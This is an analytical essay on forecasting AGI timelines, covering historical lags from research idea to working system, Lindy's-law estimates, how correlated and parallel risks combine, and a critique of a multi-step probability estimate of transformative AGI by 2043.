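Diffusion models, which generate images, took about five years to go from a published idea to excellent results. Developers add noise to a picture in small steps and train a network to undo it, so that it can turn pure noise into a new picture. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea in 2015, but their pictures were poor. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel got excellent ones by using a better network, training it to predict the noise itself, and simplifying the measure of error. Their network for small images had about 36 million parameters, fewer than AlexNet, so the main obstacle was probably the method rather than a shortage of computing power.

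The transformer needed both scaling and further training to become ChatGPT. Google researchers introduced it in June 2017, and by May 2020 OpenAI had scaled it up to 175 billion parameters in GPT-3. In the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI improved the underlying model and taught it to follow instructions, using reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of its answers. In early 2022 the company reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3.

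OpenAI's Universe, released in December 2016, was too early for a different reason. It let AI agents use more than a thousand games and other programs as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. The agents began with no knowledge of the world, and an agent that presses keys at random almost never completes a task, so it gets hardly any reward to learn from. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a desktop. It completed 14.9% of the tasks on a standard test, where people complete about 72%. These newer agents start from a pretrained model, which already contains knowledge of what forms and buttons are for. Nobody had built such a model in 2016, so OpenAI could not have solved the problem with more computing power.

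### Choosing the dates

Each of these lags depends on which events count as the beginning and the end:

| Idea | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970, the mathematical method | 2012, AlexNet | 42 |
| Backpropagation | 1986, use in layered networks | 1989, reading postcodes | 3 |
| Diffusion | 2015, first paper | 2020, excellent images | 5 |
| Transformer | 2017, first paper | 2020, GPT-3 | 3 |
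| Transformer | 2017, first paper | 2022, ChatGPT | 5 |
| Computer use | 2016, Universe | 2024, Anthropic's desktop agent | 8 |
| Computer use | 2020, GPT-3 | 2024, Anthropic's desktop agent | 4 |

The choice of start and end points can make the lag look long. For example, 73 years passed between the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943 and the 2016 match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. People also look for an idea's earliest precursor once it has succeeded, so the lag looks longer in hindsight than it did at the time.

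For execution risk, it makes sense to start counting when there was good reason to think the design was sound, and to stop when a system demonstrated the capability rather than when a product became popular. Backpropagation probably reached that starting point in the late 1980s, about 25 years before AlexNet. GPT-3 could write essays and simple programs three years after the transformer was introduced, but it took closer to five years to get systems that reliably did what a user asked.

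### Could a new approach reach AGI in seven years?

The choice of dates was also central to an online argument in October 2025 between Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, and a sceptic who put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%. The sceptic thought that language models would not become AGI, and that a new approach, even if found soon, was extremely unlikely to get from conception to AGI in seven years. Byrnes also doubts that language models will become AGI, so they disagreed only about the new approach.

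Some of the sceptic's evidence against language models is out of date. When the sceptic cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the best systems scored under 30% on it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. That result makes a new approach look less necessary, but it doesn't show how long one would take to develop.

Byrnes used language models to show how much can change in seven years. In 2018 they were an obscure line of research, and it would have sounded absurd to predict that by 2025 they would pass PhD-level exams and solve olympiad mathematics problems. He suggested starting from roughly even odds that a new approach could reach AGI in seven years. He said he would not have objected to a figure under 20%, but that nothing justified one under 0.1%.

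The sceptic replied that language models were still not AGI after those seven years. Even among people who expected them to become AGI, most thought it would take another two to seven years, for a total of 9 to 14. This answers the example well but doesn't support near-certainty, because if one approach might take nine years, it is hard to rule out another taking seven. The sceptic also said that the 0.1% referred to AGI by any route and that the doubt about a new approach was an intuition.

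The sceptic's better evidence came from two researchers who have their own plans for AGI. One of them, Yann LeCun, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more". He expected systems that learn from video, remember, reason and plan, and said that many of the basic techniques existed. Getting them to work together was "another story", and he expected problems that nobody had encountered yet. His estimate implies at least 12 years from his 2022 paper, and most of his reasons are about integration risk.

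In 2022, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton and colleagues published the Alberta Plan, which sets out 12 steps towards an agent that keeps learning from its own experience. Sutton gave a 25% chance of understanding the fundamentals of intelligence by 2030 and 50% by 2040, according to DataFunTalk's summary, *Interview with Rich Sutton on Continuous Learning, Reinforcement Learning*. It isn't clear whether he meant a theory or a working machine, which could come years after the theory.

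Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue the plan. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he calls the goal "within reach". Four years into the plan, the second of its 12 steps is still unfinished. That step is much better continual deep learning, in which a network keeps learning without overwriting what it knows, and Sutton says the company hopes to develop it "in the next couple years". He considers it almost the most important step because it makes the others possible, so the remaining ten may go faster.

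The sceptic considered both estimates optimistic because researchers tend to believe in their own programmes. That may well be right, but Sutton's 25% within eight years would have to be far too high to be compatible with 0.1%. The sceptic also argued that unconventional ideas are hard to fund. This is less of a problem for LeCun, whose company is well funded, but few researchers are as famous.

### The last obscure paper

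Byrnes agreed that the path from the first obscure paper to AGI takes much longer than seven years, but he would count from the last obscure paper, after which the results are too good to ignore. He argued that the right approach may already have spent decades in development without attracting attention, because it cannot yet do anything impressive.

Byrnes makes the fuller case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Once a brain-like approach becomes clearly relevant to AGI, he expects it to need 0–2 years and perhaps 0–30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes thinks language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but still need much more work because imitation has limits. He thinks a brain-like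 system would have to build its understanding from nothing, so most of the difficult research would be over by the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't.

His analogy is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, and little more to go far beyond it. The earlier AlphaGo also fits this pattern, since it beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, a much stronger player, five months later. But Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can practise by playing millions of simulated games, whereas it can't practise running a company that way.

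Counting from the first paper gives a better estimate of how long a research programme takes, while counting from the last obscure paper gives a better estimate of how much warning the public would get. Counting from the later paper shortens the lag without bringing AGI any closer, and Byrnes's own rough guess for AGI is still 5 to 25 years. The last obscure paper is also hard to identify until the next one has become famous. Neural networks stopped being obscure in 2012, and 14 years later people still dispute whether any system counts as AGI. Byrnes would say that these were the wrong kind of network, so this history does not refute him, but it gives little support for a two-year lag.

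### Byrnes's estimate of the building time

Four years before that argument, Byrnes had estimated how long it would take to build a brain-like system once somebody understood how. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) starts from four assumptions, which he did not fully believe: that human intelligence depends on a particular learning algorithm, that this algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network, that people could understand it but nobody does yet, and that someone will eventually work it out, leading to AI that transforms the world.

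He thought that if all this was true, there was a better than 25% chance that industrial systems would be able to train the algorithm fully less than ten years after people understood it.

A new kind of algorithm would need its own software, and probably its own chips and trained engineers. Deep learning took about seven years to acquire these, from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019. Google released the programming library TensorFlow in 2015, and PyTorch and Google's first specialized AI chip followed in 2016. Byrnes shortens the seven years to an estimated 3–6 for a new algorithm, because the data centers, investors and experience running big parallel jobs would carry over.

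Three years looks optimistic given how long linear attention took. Researchers proposed it for transformers in 2020, and Kimi K3, in 2026, was the first model of its size to rely mostly on it. Developers had chips and a mature software industry throughout those six years, and linear attention is a much smaller change than the one Byrnes had in mind. But few laboratories had a strong reason to hurry, since ordinary attention worked well.

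**Training time.** Byrnes took a median estimate that matching a brain requires $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second. Thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds, so a whole upbringing takes

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, used about $10^{23}$ operations in 14 days. Ten times as many operations at the same speed would take 140 days, with the system processing about 80 seconds of experience per second of real time.

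This estimate holds only if engineers can divide the job among chips as well as DeepMind did. That is its least certain part, and an error here could add decades. A 2015 comparison, based on how fast supercomputers move data, implied that they could not quite run a brain at normal speed, in which case a single upbringing would take decades. Byrnes objected that the comparison treats nearly every signal as passing from one chip to another. Most connections in a brain are short and would stay within one chip, and he calculated that this would cut the traffic between chips about a thousandfold. He also warned that he was not an expert on parallel computing.

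Byrnes expected to need only one or two full training runs, plus many small experiments. He based this on GPT-3, which he believed OpenAI had trained at full size only once, with settings extrapolated from smaller models. Two runs of 140 days would take about nine months. He allowed up to five years for all of the training.

GPT-3 is a favourable precedent, because OpenAI had already trained a smaller model of the same kind and knew how error fell as such models grew. Developers of a new algorithm would not know this. GPT-4.5 took about two years from planning to release, even though it scaled up a familiar kind of model. A few years therefore seems a more realistic estimate for the first full-sized system than nine months, and it is still within Byrnes's limit.

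The ranges add up to roughly 3 to 11 years, so "under ten" is a fair summary if the assumptions hold. They leave out the time needed to discover the algorithm, and the possibility that people understand the principle but lack some essential detail, as happened with diffusion between 2015 and 2020.

### Alexander's calculation

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI could be close even if language models never become AGI. His landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, multilayer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason at length in 2024. To estimate the time until the next discovery, he applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will on average last about as long again as it has lasted already.

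Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the rule with a geyser. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, the next eruption is probably not far off, but if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be a remarkable coincidence for a visitor to arrive in the final hour before the next one.

The formula follows from assuming that we are looking at a random moment. Let an approach be $t$ years old. If we have no idea how far through its reign we are, the fraction already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next approach will take more than $s$ further years only if that fraction is below $t/(t+s)$, so

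$$P(\text{more than } s \text{ further years}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. Setting $s = 9$ gives a 9/18, or 50%, chance of waiting more than nine years for the next approach, so the median wait is nine years. Setting $s = 3$ gives a 9/12, or 75%, chance of waiting more than three years, which leaves a 25% chance that the next approach comes within three. For something as important as deep learning, which was 16 years old, the median wait is 16 years, and there is a 25% chance that it comes within a little over five. Alexander concludes that even people who insist on a new approach should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

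The formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next transformer, and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. Anyone who accepts early dates because of the formula should accept the late ones too.

The same curve can come from a different starting point, as Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains. Let the chance of a breakthrough be the same every year, but unknown. Each year without one is evidence that the chance is low, so the expected wait gets longer. Ord also works out what happens if the underlying rate changes over time. Applied to the nine-year-old transformer, his results give approximately:

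| Rate of discovery | Chance of waiting more than $s$ years | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to time | $\left(\frac{t}{t+s}\right)^2$ | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Stays constant | $\frac{t}{t+s}$ | 3 years | 9 years |
| Falls with the square root of time | $\sqrt{\frac{t}{t+s}}$ | 7 years | 27 years |

Alexander expects discovery to speed up because there are more researchers than ever and AI systems will join them. He calls the Lindy figures a useful upper bound. He grants that the easy ideas may already have been found, but thinks growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for that. The median wait could be under four years or as much as 27, depending largely on whether he is right.

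The median wait also depends on which landmark we count from. If long reasoning counts as a new approach, the current approach was two years old in 2026 and the median wait is two years. Alexander avoids this by asking for something as revolutionary as the transformer, but which advances qualify is a matter of judgement.

### How the two estimates fit the cases

A forecaster using the formula in 1976, nine years after the layered networks on Alexander's list, would have given even odds that the next big approach would arrive by 1985. Modern deep learning came in 2010. The formula implied a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so it was not badly wrong. A forecaster using it in 2014 would have given even odds of another big approach by 2018, and the transformer arrived in 2017.

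But the formula can hardly fail a test like this. Its median date is too early in the first half of any completed gap and too late in the second half, so somebody who checks at regular intervals will find it wrong in each direction equally often. The same would be true of the gaps between a geyser's eruptions. Astral Codex Ten recommends the rule only when we know nothing about the process, and we do know something about how AI ideas develop from the cases above.

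These cases mostly tell us about the time after discovery, which the formula leaves out. Alexander argues that this delay will be short, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies now have the computers. AlexNet supports his argument, since a lack of data and chips had held back its predecessors. The transformer supports it only partly, because nearly half of those five years came after GPT-3 had reached its full size. Diffusion needed a better method, and computer use needed a pretrained model. Linear attention took six years even though computing power grew enormously during that time.

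If a discovery takes $L$ years to become a working system, every date in the formula moves $L$ years later. With a five-year delay, as for diffusion, the time to a 25% chance of a successor to the transformer rises from three years to eight, and the median from nine to 14. With a two-year delay, the figures are five and 11 years. Alexander's claim that a new approach need not be a significant source of delay depends on $L$ being small.

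He has another argument for a small $L$. If scaling stops working, he expects laboratories to try the many proposals they already have and find a successor within months. This resembles Byrnes's point about ideas that develop in obscurity. The prediction is plausible for methods that fit into existing models. But Javed, Sutton's co-founder, told Sequoia Capital that their continual-learning methods could not simply be added to a finished model, and a developer would have to train a new one from scratch. That training alone would take months, and it would start only after the smaller tests had worked.

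The cases suggest that forecasters should allow at least two years between a discovery and a working system, and more if the discovery does not fit existing models.

### Schedules in other engineering

People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, a tendency that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Even when asked to assume that everything would go badly, they predicted an average of 49 days.

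Large projects also usually run late or over budget. Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Average cost overruns were 1% for solar power, 73% for information technology and 120% for nuclear power. In an earlier study of 1,471 information technology projects, Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier found that one in six overran badly, by an average of 200% on cost and almost 70% on schedule.

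Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, and builders get better at installing them, while a nuclear plant is closer to a one-off. Retraining a model like GPT-4 is now more like building a solar farm, and the first full-sized run of a new algorithm would be more like building a nuclear plant.

Gregory Dubos, Joseph Saleh and Robert Braun (2008) compared schedule slips in past space programmes with NASA's technology readiness levels, which rate how mature a technology is. The average slip fell steeply as readiness at the start of a programme rose. An AI approach that exists only as a paper or a small demonstration would be near the bottom of that scale, so its developers' schedule needs a large extra margin.

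Insiders can also be much too pessimistic. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Their gliders had produced far less lift than published figures predicted, and after that disappointing season they built a wind tunnel and measured wing shapes for themselves. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%, and in December 1942 he led the team that produced one. (Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable, since things with a 10% chance do sometimes happen.)

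Wright and Fermi were judging whether an unsolved problem had a solution, while the students already knew what a thesis involved. The planning fallacy is therefore a good reason to lengthen estimates of the building stage, such as Byrnes's 3–6 years for tools, but a much weaker reason to think the discovery itself is far away.

### The ideas that are missing from the list

Backpropagation, diffusion and the transformer are on the list because they worked, so an average of the times they took leaves out every idea that has not worked yet. The list omits Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing it down as rules. Four decades of work on it have not produced general intelligence. Webmind and OpenCog are also missing.

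The effect can be large. Suppose researchers proposed ten approaches in 2010, and four have worked, after 3, 5, 7 and 9 years. Three of the four successes (75%) took seven years or less, but those three are only 30% of all the approaches proposed.

A forecaster needs the chance that a *sound* idea works within seven years, which neither figure quite measures. If three of the six unfinished approaches are unsound, that chance is three out of seven, or 43%. If all six are unsound, it is three out of four, or 75%. Researchers usually find out which ideas were sound by getting them to work, so we can't determine the number from the historical record.

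## How do many separate risks combine into a probability and a date?

If past cases cannot settle how likely a project is to succeed, a forecaster can list the conditions it has to meet, estimate each one and combine the estimates. The chain rule of probability gives the correct way to do this. For conditions $A_1$ to $A_n$,

$$P(A_1,\dots,A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

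Each factor is the chance that a condition holds, given that all the earlier ones do. The rule works in any order, but people often put in the chance of each condition taken alone, which can be quite different. (Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten factors to put transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, and critics of such arguments speak of a multiple-stage fallacy.)

Suppose a new AI system has to meet ten conditions, such as a working network, clean data and a reward that favours the intended behaviour, and each has a 90% chance. If the conditions are independent, learning that some of them hold says nothing about the others, so every factor is 0.9:

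$$0.9^{10} = 0.349$$

The chance of success is therefore 35%. This case resembles a single training run with a fixed budget and deadline, where ten unrelated things can go wrong and nobody can start again.

### Shared causes

The conditions in a real training run are often related. OpenAI's team chased several bugs in GPT-4.5 that looked separate and all came from one faulty line of code. An unreliable new cluster could also threaten many conditions at once. Suppose there is an even chance that the cluster is good, in which case each condition holds with a probability of 98%, or bad, in which case the figure is 82%. Each condition still has a 90% chance overall, but now the chance that all ten hold is

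$$\tfrac12(0.98^{10}) + \tfrac12(0.82^{10}) = \tfrac12(0.817) + \tfrac12(0.137) = 0.477$$

or 48%. The chain rule gives the same answer through factors that rise. The first is 90%, but each success makes it more likely that the cluster is a good one, and by the tenth condition the factor is 95%. A forecaster who used 90% throughout would be right about every condition taken alone and still too pessimistic about the whole.

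### Second attempts

Retries can help much more. Go back to independent conditions, and let the team try each one a second time if the first attempt fails. A condition now fails only if both attempts do, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%:

$$(1 - 0.1^2)^{10} = 0.99^{10} = 0.904$$

That raises the chance of success from 35% to 90%. The closest real case is a crash caused by a random chip failure. The job restarts from a checkpoint on another chip, and there is no particular reason to expect that chip to fail too.

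Some failures repeat, however. Argonne's model with 80 billion parameters failed under three different optimisers, apparently because all three runs used the same number format. If a second attempt has only a 50% chance of succeeding after the first has failed, each condition has a 95% chance of holding, and all ten have a chance of $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. A retry is much more likely to succeed if the team has found out what went wrong.

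### Several teams

Now let three teams try, each with the original 35% chance and no retries. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.349)^3 = 1 - 0.276 = 0.724$$

or 72%. This would describe three laboratories with different designs, suppliers and staff, and the leading AI developers do not fit that description very well.

AI developers depend on the same few factories. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging in 2025. CoWoS joins memory and processor in one package. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the capacity for making the most advanced processors. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC also essentially controls CoWoS, and three companies make the memory. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's therefore still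 depends on TSMC. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that AI chipmakers were still short of chips in July 2026 because TSMC's capacity was tight.

Staff and methods also overlap. Fortune (2026) described elite researchers moving between rival laboratories "at dizzying speed", and they take their habits and assumptions with them. Most leading language models are transformers trained in similar stages, so if that approach lacks something essential, all of those models lack it.

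Suppose each team's ten conditions depend on a shared cause, as in the cluster example, so that each team has a 48% chance of success. If the teams' luck is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. If they all share the same luck, the chance is 99% when it is good and 36% when it is bad, for an average of 68%. So correlation between the conditions one team must meet makes that team more likely to succeed, but correlation between teams makes it less likely that at least one will.

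People working separately on the same problem can make the same mistakes. The classic evidence dates from 1986, when engineers hoped to make software safer by running several separately written versions and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same anti-missile program without discussing it. The programs were very reliable, but in a million tests, two or more failed together 1,255 times. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 joint failures. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

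AI programmers have the same weakness. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They counted 429 joint failures, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one bad program produced more than half of all the failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

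Using different models makes failures somewhat more independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from different models gave 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with less than 30% when the same model wrote all five. These percentages don't transfer to AI laboratories, because the programs were small and had exact specifications, and because a vote needs a majority while the first AGI needs only one successful team. But they are a good reason not to assume that teams fail independently just because they work separately.

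The 72% leaves out a large benefit of sharing, because it assumes that each team must meet all ten conditions by itself. If the three teams pooled their solutions, a condition would fail only if all three failed at it, with a probability of 0.1%, and all ten would hold with a probability of $0.999^{10}$, or 99%. Laboratories that publish their methods and researchers who change employers move the field some way towards this. But researchers who change employers also spread blind spots, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

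### How long ten tasks take

Predicting a date also requires assumptions about time. Suppose each of the ten conditions requires a task that takes a year on average, with exponentially distributed durations. The chance of finishing a task in the next month is then the same however long the work has already taken. This is a reasonable model of looking for a bug with no idea where it is.

If people work on all ten tasks in parallel, the project ends when the last one does. With ten tasks open, the first finishes after a tenth of a year on average. With nine open, the next takes another ninth of a year, and so on until a single task is left, which takes a full year:

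$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{2} + 1 = 2.93\ \text{years}$$

To get the median, note that one task is finished by time $t$ with probability $1 - e^{-t}$. All ten are finished with even odds when

$$(1 - e^{-t})^{10} = \tfrac12$$

which gives $t = 2.70$ years. If each task has to wait for the one before, the average total is ten years. Most AI projects are somewhere in between, since engineers can prepare data while others test the network, but reinforcement learning has to wait for pretraining.

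If ten parallel tasks each take one year on average, a planner might promise the whole project in a year. The chance of keeping that promise is $0.632^{10}$, or about 1%. An early finish can make up for a late one when tasks follow one another, but not when they run in parallel, because the project still has to wait for the slowest task. This makes projects late even when the individual estimates are free of the planning fallacy.

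The delay also depends on how much the durations vary. If each task took between 6 and 18 months, with every duration in that range equally likely, the last of the ten would finish after about 17 months on average instead of 35. Routine work is closer to this narrower range, while research is closer to the exponential case.

The US Government Accountability Office calls the problem merge bias. Its *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and with a third such test it drops to 22%. The guide also describes a Coast Guard ship with 3,920 activities still to complete. One key milestone depended on 57 converging activities and was already five days behind, yet the program's review had identified only one risk. Even if each of the 57 had an independent 99% chance of finishing on time,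 there would be only a 56% chance that all of them did.

Simulations that allow for this can give better dates, though not exact ones. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* covers a medical center that had to be finished by 29 August 2011. GAO's simulation found that date very unlikely and gave even odds of acceptance by 1 March 2012. The actual date was 14 December 2011. The simulation was right that the deadline would slip, but its own middle estimate was two and a half months too late. (It had assumed that nobody would act to reduce the risks.)

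### Delay and permanent failure

Suppose each attempt at a condition takes a year, and the team works on all ten conditions at once and can retry the failed ones as often as necessary. The 35% is then the chance of finishing within the first year, and the chance rises to 90% after two years and 99% after three. When a team can retry failures, execution risk delays success more than it lowers the chance of eventual success.

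Some failures do end a project. The money can run out, as it did for Babbage and Webmind. The team can disperse, and even a rich company may have trouble keeping people. Fortune (2026) reported in January that researchers were leaving Thinking Machines Lab, at least one of them for OpenAI, about six months after the company raised around $2 billion. An approach can also be discredited, fairly or not, and then nobody will pay for another attempt.

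Suppose there is a 20% chance that the project ends for good after each unsuccessful year. The second year then adds only 80% of the 55.5 percentage points it would have added otherwise, so the chance of success by the end of that year is 34.9 + 0.8 × 55.5, or about 79%.

| By the end of | Unlimited retries | 20% chance of ending after each unsuccessful year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 35% | 35% |
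| Year 2 | 90% | 79% |
| Year 3 | 99% | 85% |
| Ever | 100% | 85% |

Delay also makes permanent failure more likely, because a slow project has more time to lose its funding. If each attempt took two years instead of one, with the same 20% risk for each extra year, the chance of ever succeeding would fall from 85% to 74%.

A failure that permanently stops one team may only delay the field. MiniMax gave up on linear attention, but Moonshot AI soon made it work in a larger model, and Webmind's design continued in OpenCog after the company closed. A forecast of AGI by any route therefore needs a different risk of permanent failure from a forecast about one laboratory. The whole field would stop only if something, such as a lasting collapse in funding, stopped every team and kept new ones from starting.

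Retries also cannot achieve an impossible goal. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) allowed for this possibility in forecasting AGI, defined as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. It treated each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial with an unknown chance of success. In one version, Davidson began with a 20% probability that AGI was impossible and, if it was possible, a 1-in-300 chance of success in the first year. Sixty-four years without AGI raised the 20% to only 23%, because with such a low chance, that long a wait was likely even if AGI was possible. With a first-year chance of 1 in 10, the same 64 years raised it to 67%.

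The version with 1 in 300 implies a 77% chance that AGI will arrive eventually, if research continues, but only a 3% chance that it will arrive by 2036. Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, so the 3% is not a useful forecast now. But the example shows how the same beliefs can imply that AGI is likely eventually and very unlikely soon.

### Updating as conditions are met

A forecaster should revise both the probability and the date as the team meets conditions. For the running example, without retries in the first two columns, the revisions are:

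| Conditions met | Chance the rest hold, if independent | Chance the rest hold, with a shared cause | Average wait, tasks in parallel | Average wait, tasks in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 48% | 2.9 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 59% | 75% | 2.3 years | 5 years |
| 9 | 90% | 95% | 1 year | 1 year |

When a team works on tasks in parallel and has finished half of them, more than three-quarters of the expected time still remains, because the quick tasks tend to finish first. Counting finished tasks would make the completion date look much closer than it is.

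Bad news can change the forecast more than good news. If the conditions are independent and the first one fails, the chance that the other nine all hold on the first try stays at 39%. With a shared cause, that failure is nine times as likely on a bad cluster as on a good one, so the chance that the cluster is good drops from 50% to 10%. The chance that the other nine all hold on the first try then drops from 50% to 23%. A forecaster who expects a shared cause should therefore revise the forecast sharply after an early failure, until somebody finds an explanation for it that does not affect the other conditions.

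A long wait with no result is weaker evidence against finishing soon if many parts have to come together. With ten parallel tasks, the chance of finishing in the first year is 1%. If the project is still unfinished when the next year begins, the chance of finishing that year is 23% in the second year and 48% in the third. Davidson found a similar pattern over a longer period when he split AGI into independent parts and adjusted the inputs to keep the chance of success within the first 100 years the same. Success became less likely in the early decades and more likely later, and the 2020 forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. But his model used only the fact that at least one part was unfinished. Someone who knows that several difficult parts are still missing may reasonably give a lower figure.

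## Do the many steps still required make early AGI unlikely?

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to forecast AGI by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions it requires. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an essay contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 0.4%, a result they said surprised them.

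The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI. They set the price at $25 an hour, which covers running the system, a share of its training, and a robot body where the job needs one. They also require such systems to be in large-scale use by 2043. A machine could be as intelligent as a person, write best-selling books and advise governments, and still not count if it took too much computing power to run.

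They list ten steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have succeeded:

| Step | Chance by 2043 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
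| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The same method gives 41% for 2100. They drop the second step, because there would be time to train an AGI at human speed, and raise the probability of every other step to at least 75%. They offer this as evidence that the method is not set up to produce small numbers.

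### Where the low estimates come from

The 60% for algorithms is based on slow progress on tasks that seem easier. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but seven years later there was a shortage of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also collected 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, and 27 had already proved too optimistic.

The 40% for fast learning is based on an argument that feedback can be slow. A cook who adjusts a soufflé recipe after each attempt has to wait for one soufflé to bake before starting the next, and a faster computer would not shorten the baking time. People take 20 to 30 years to learn skilled work this way. An AGI that learned at the same speed, on hardware that became available shortly before 2043, would be ready for work around 2073. To have it ready by 2043, developers would need good simulations,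 huge records of people at work, or many copies that learn together.

The lowest figure, the 16% for running costs, takes the most steps to derive. A common estimate multiplies the brain's $10^{15}$ connections by about one signal a second and counts each signal as one arithmetic operation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply this by 1,000, because in one study it took an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single neuron. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron can fire up to 100 times a second, and they count a separate computation for each possible firing. That gives $10^{20}$ operations a second, and they use a range of $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$. They assumed that an Nvidia H100, which did about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, cost $2.50 an hour. Matching the brain's computation would therefore have cost at least $250,000 an hour in 2023.

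An AGI might need much more or much less than a brain. They treat ten levels of need as equally likely, from $10^{16}$ operations a second or less up to $10^{25}$ or more. At the lowest level, chips have to become ten times as cost-effective, which they consider 98% likely. The next three levels need improvements of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times, with chances of 48%, 8% and 2%. The other six add almost nothing, so the average is

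$$\frac{98 + 48 + 8 + 2}{10} = 15.6\%$$

They arrived at the 46% for chips and power in a similar way, using seven equally likely levels of need. These range from a level where 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that manufacturers cut into chips) would be more than enough to one where even a billion would be too few.

They estimated a 40% chance of a severe war, most likely over Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance that war derails it. They acknowledge that their figures for regulation and for delay caused by AI are guesses.

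### How much depends on the bar

Only the first two steps are about whether AI can learn to do the work. The next three are about cost, robots and quantity, and the last five are about disruption. The estimated probability of the first two steps both succeeding is 24%, sixty times the estimate for all ten.

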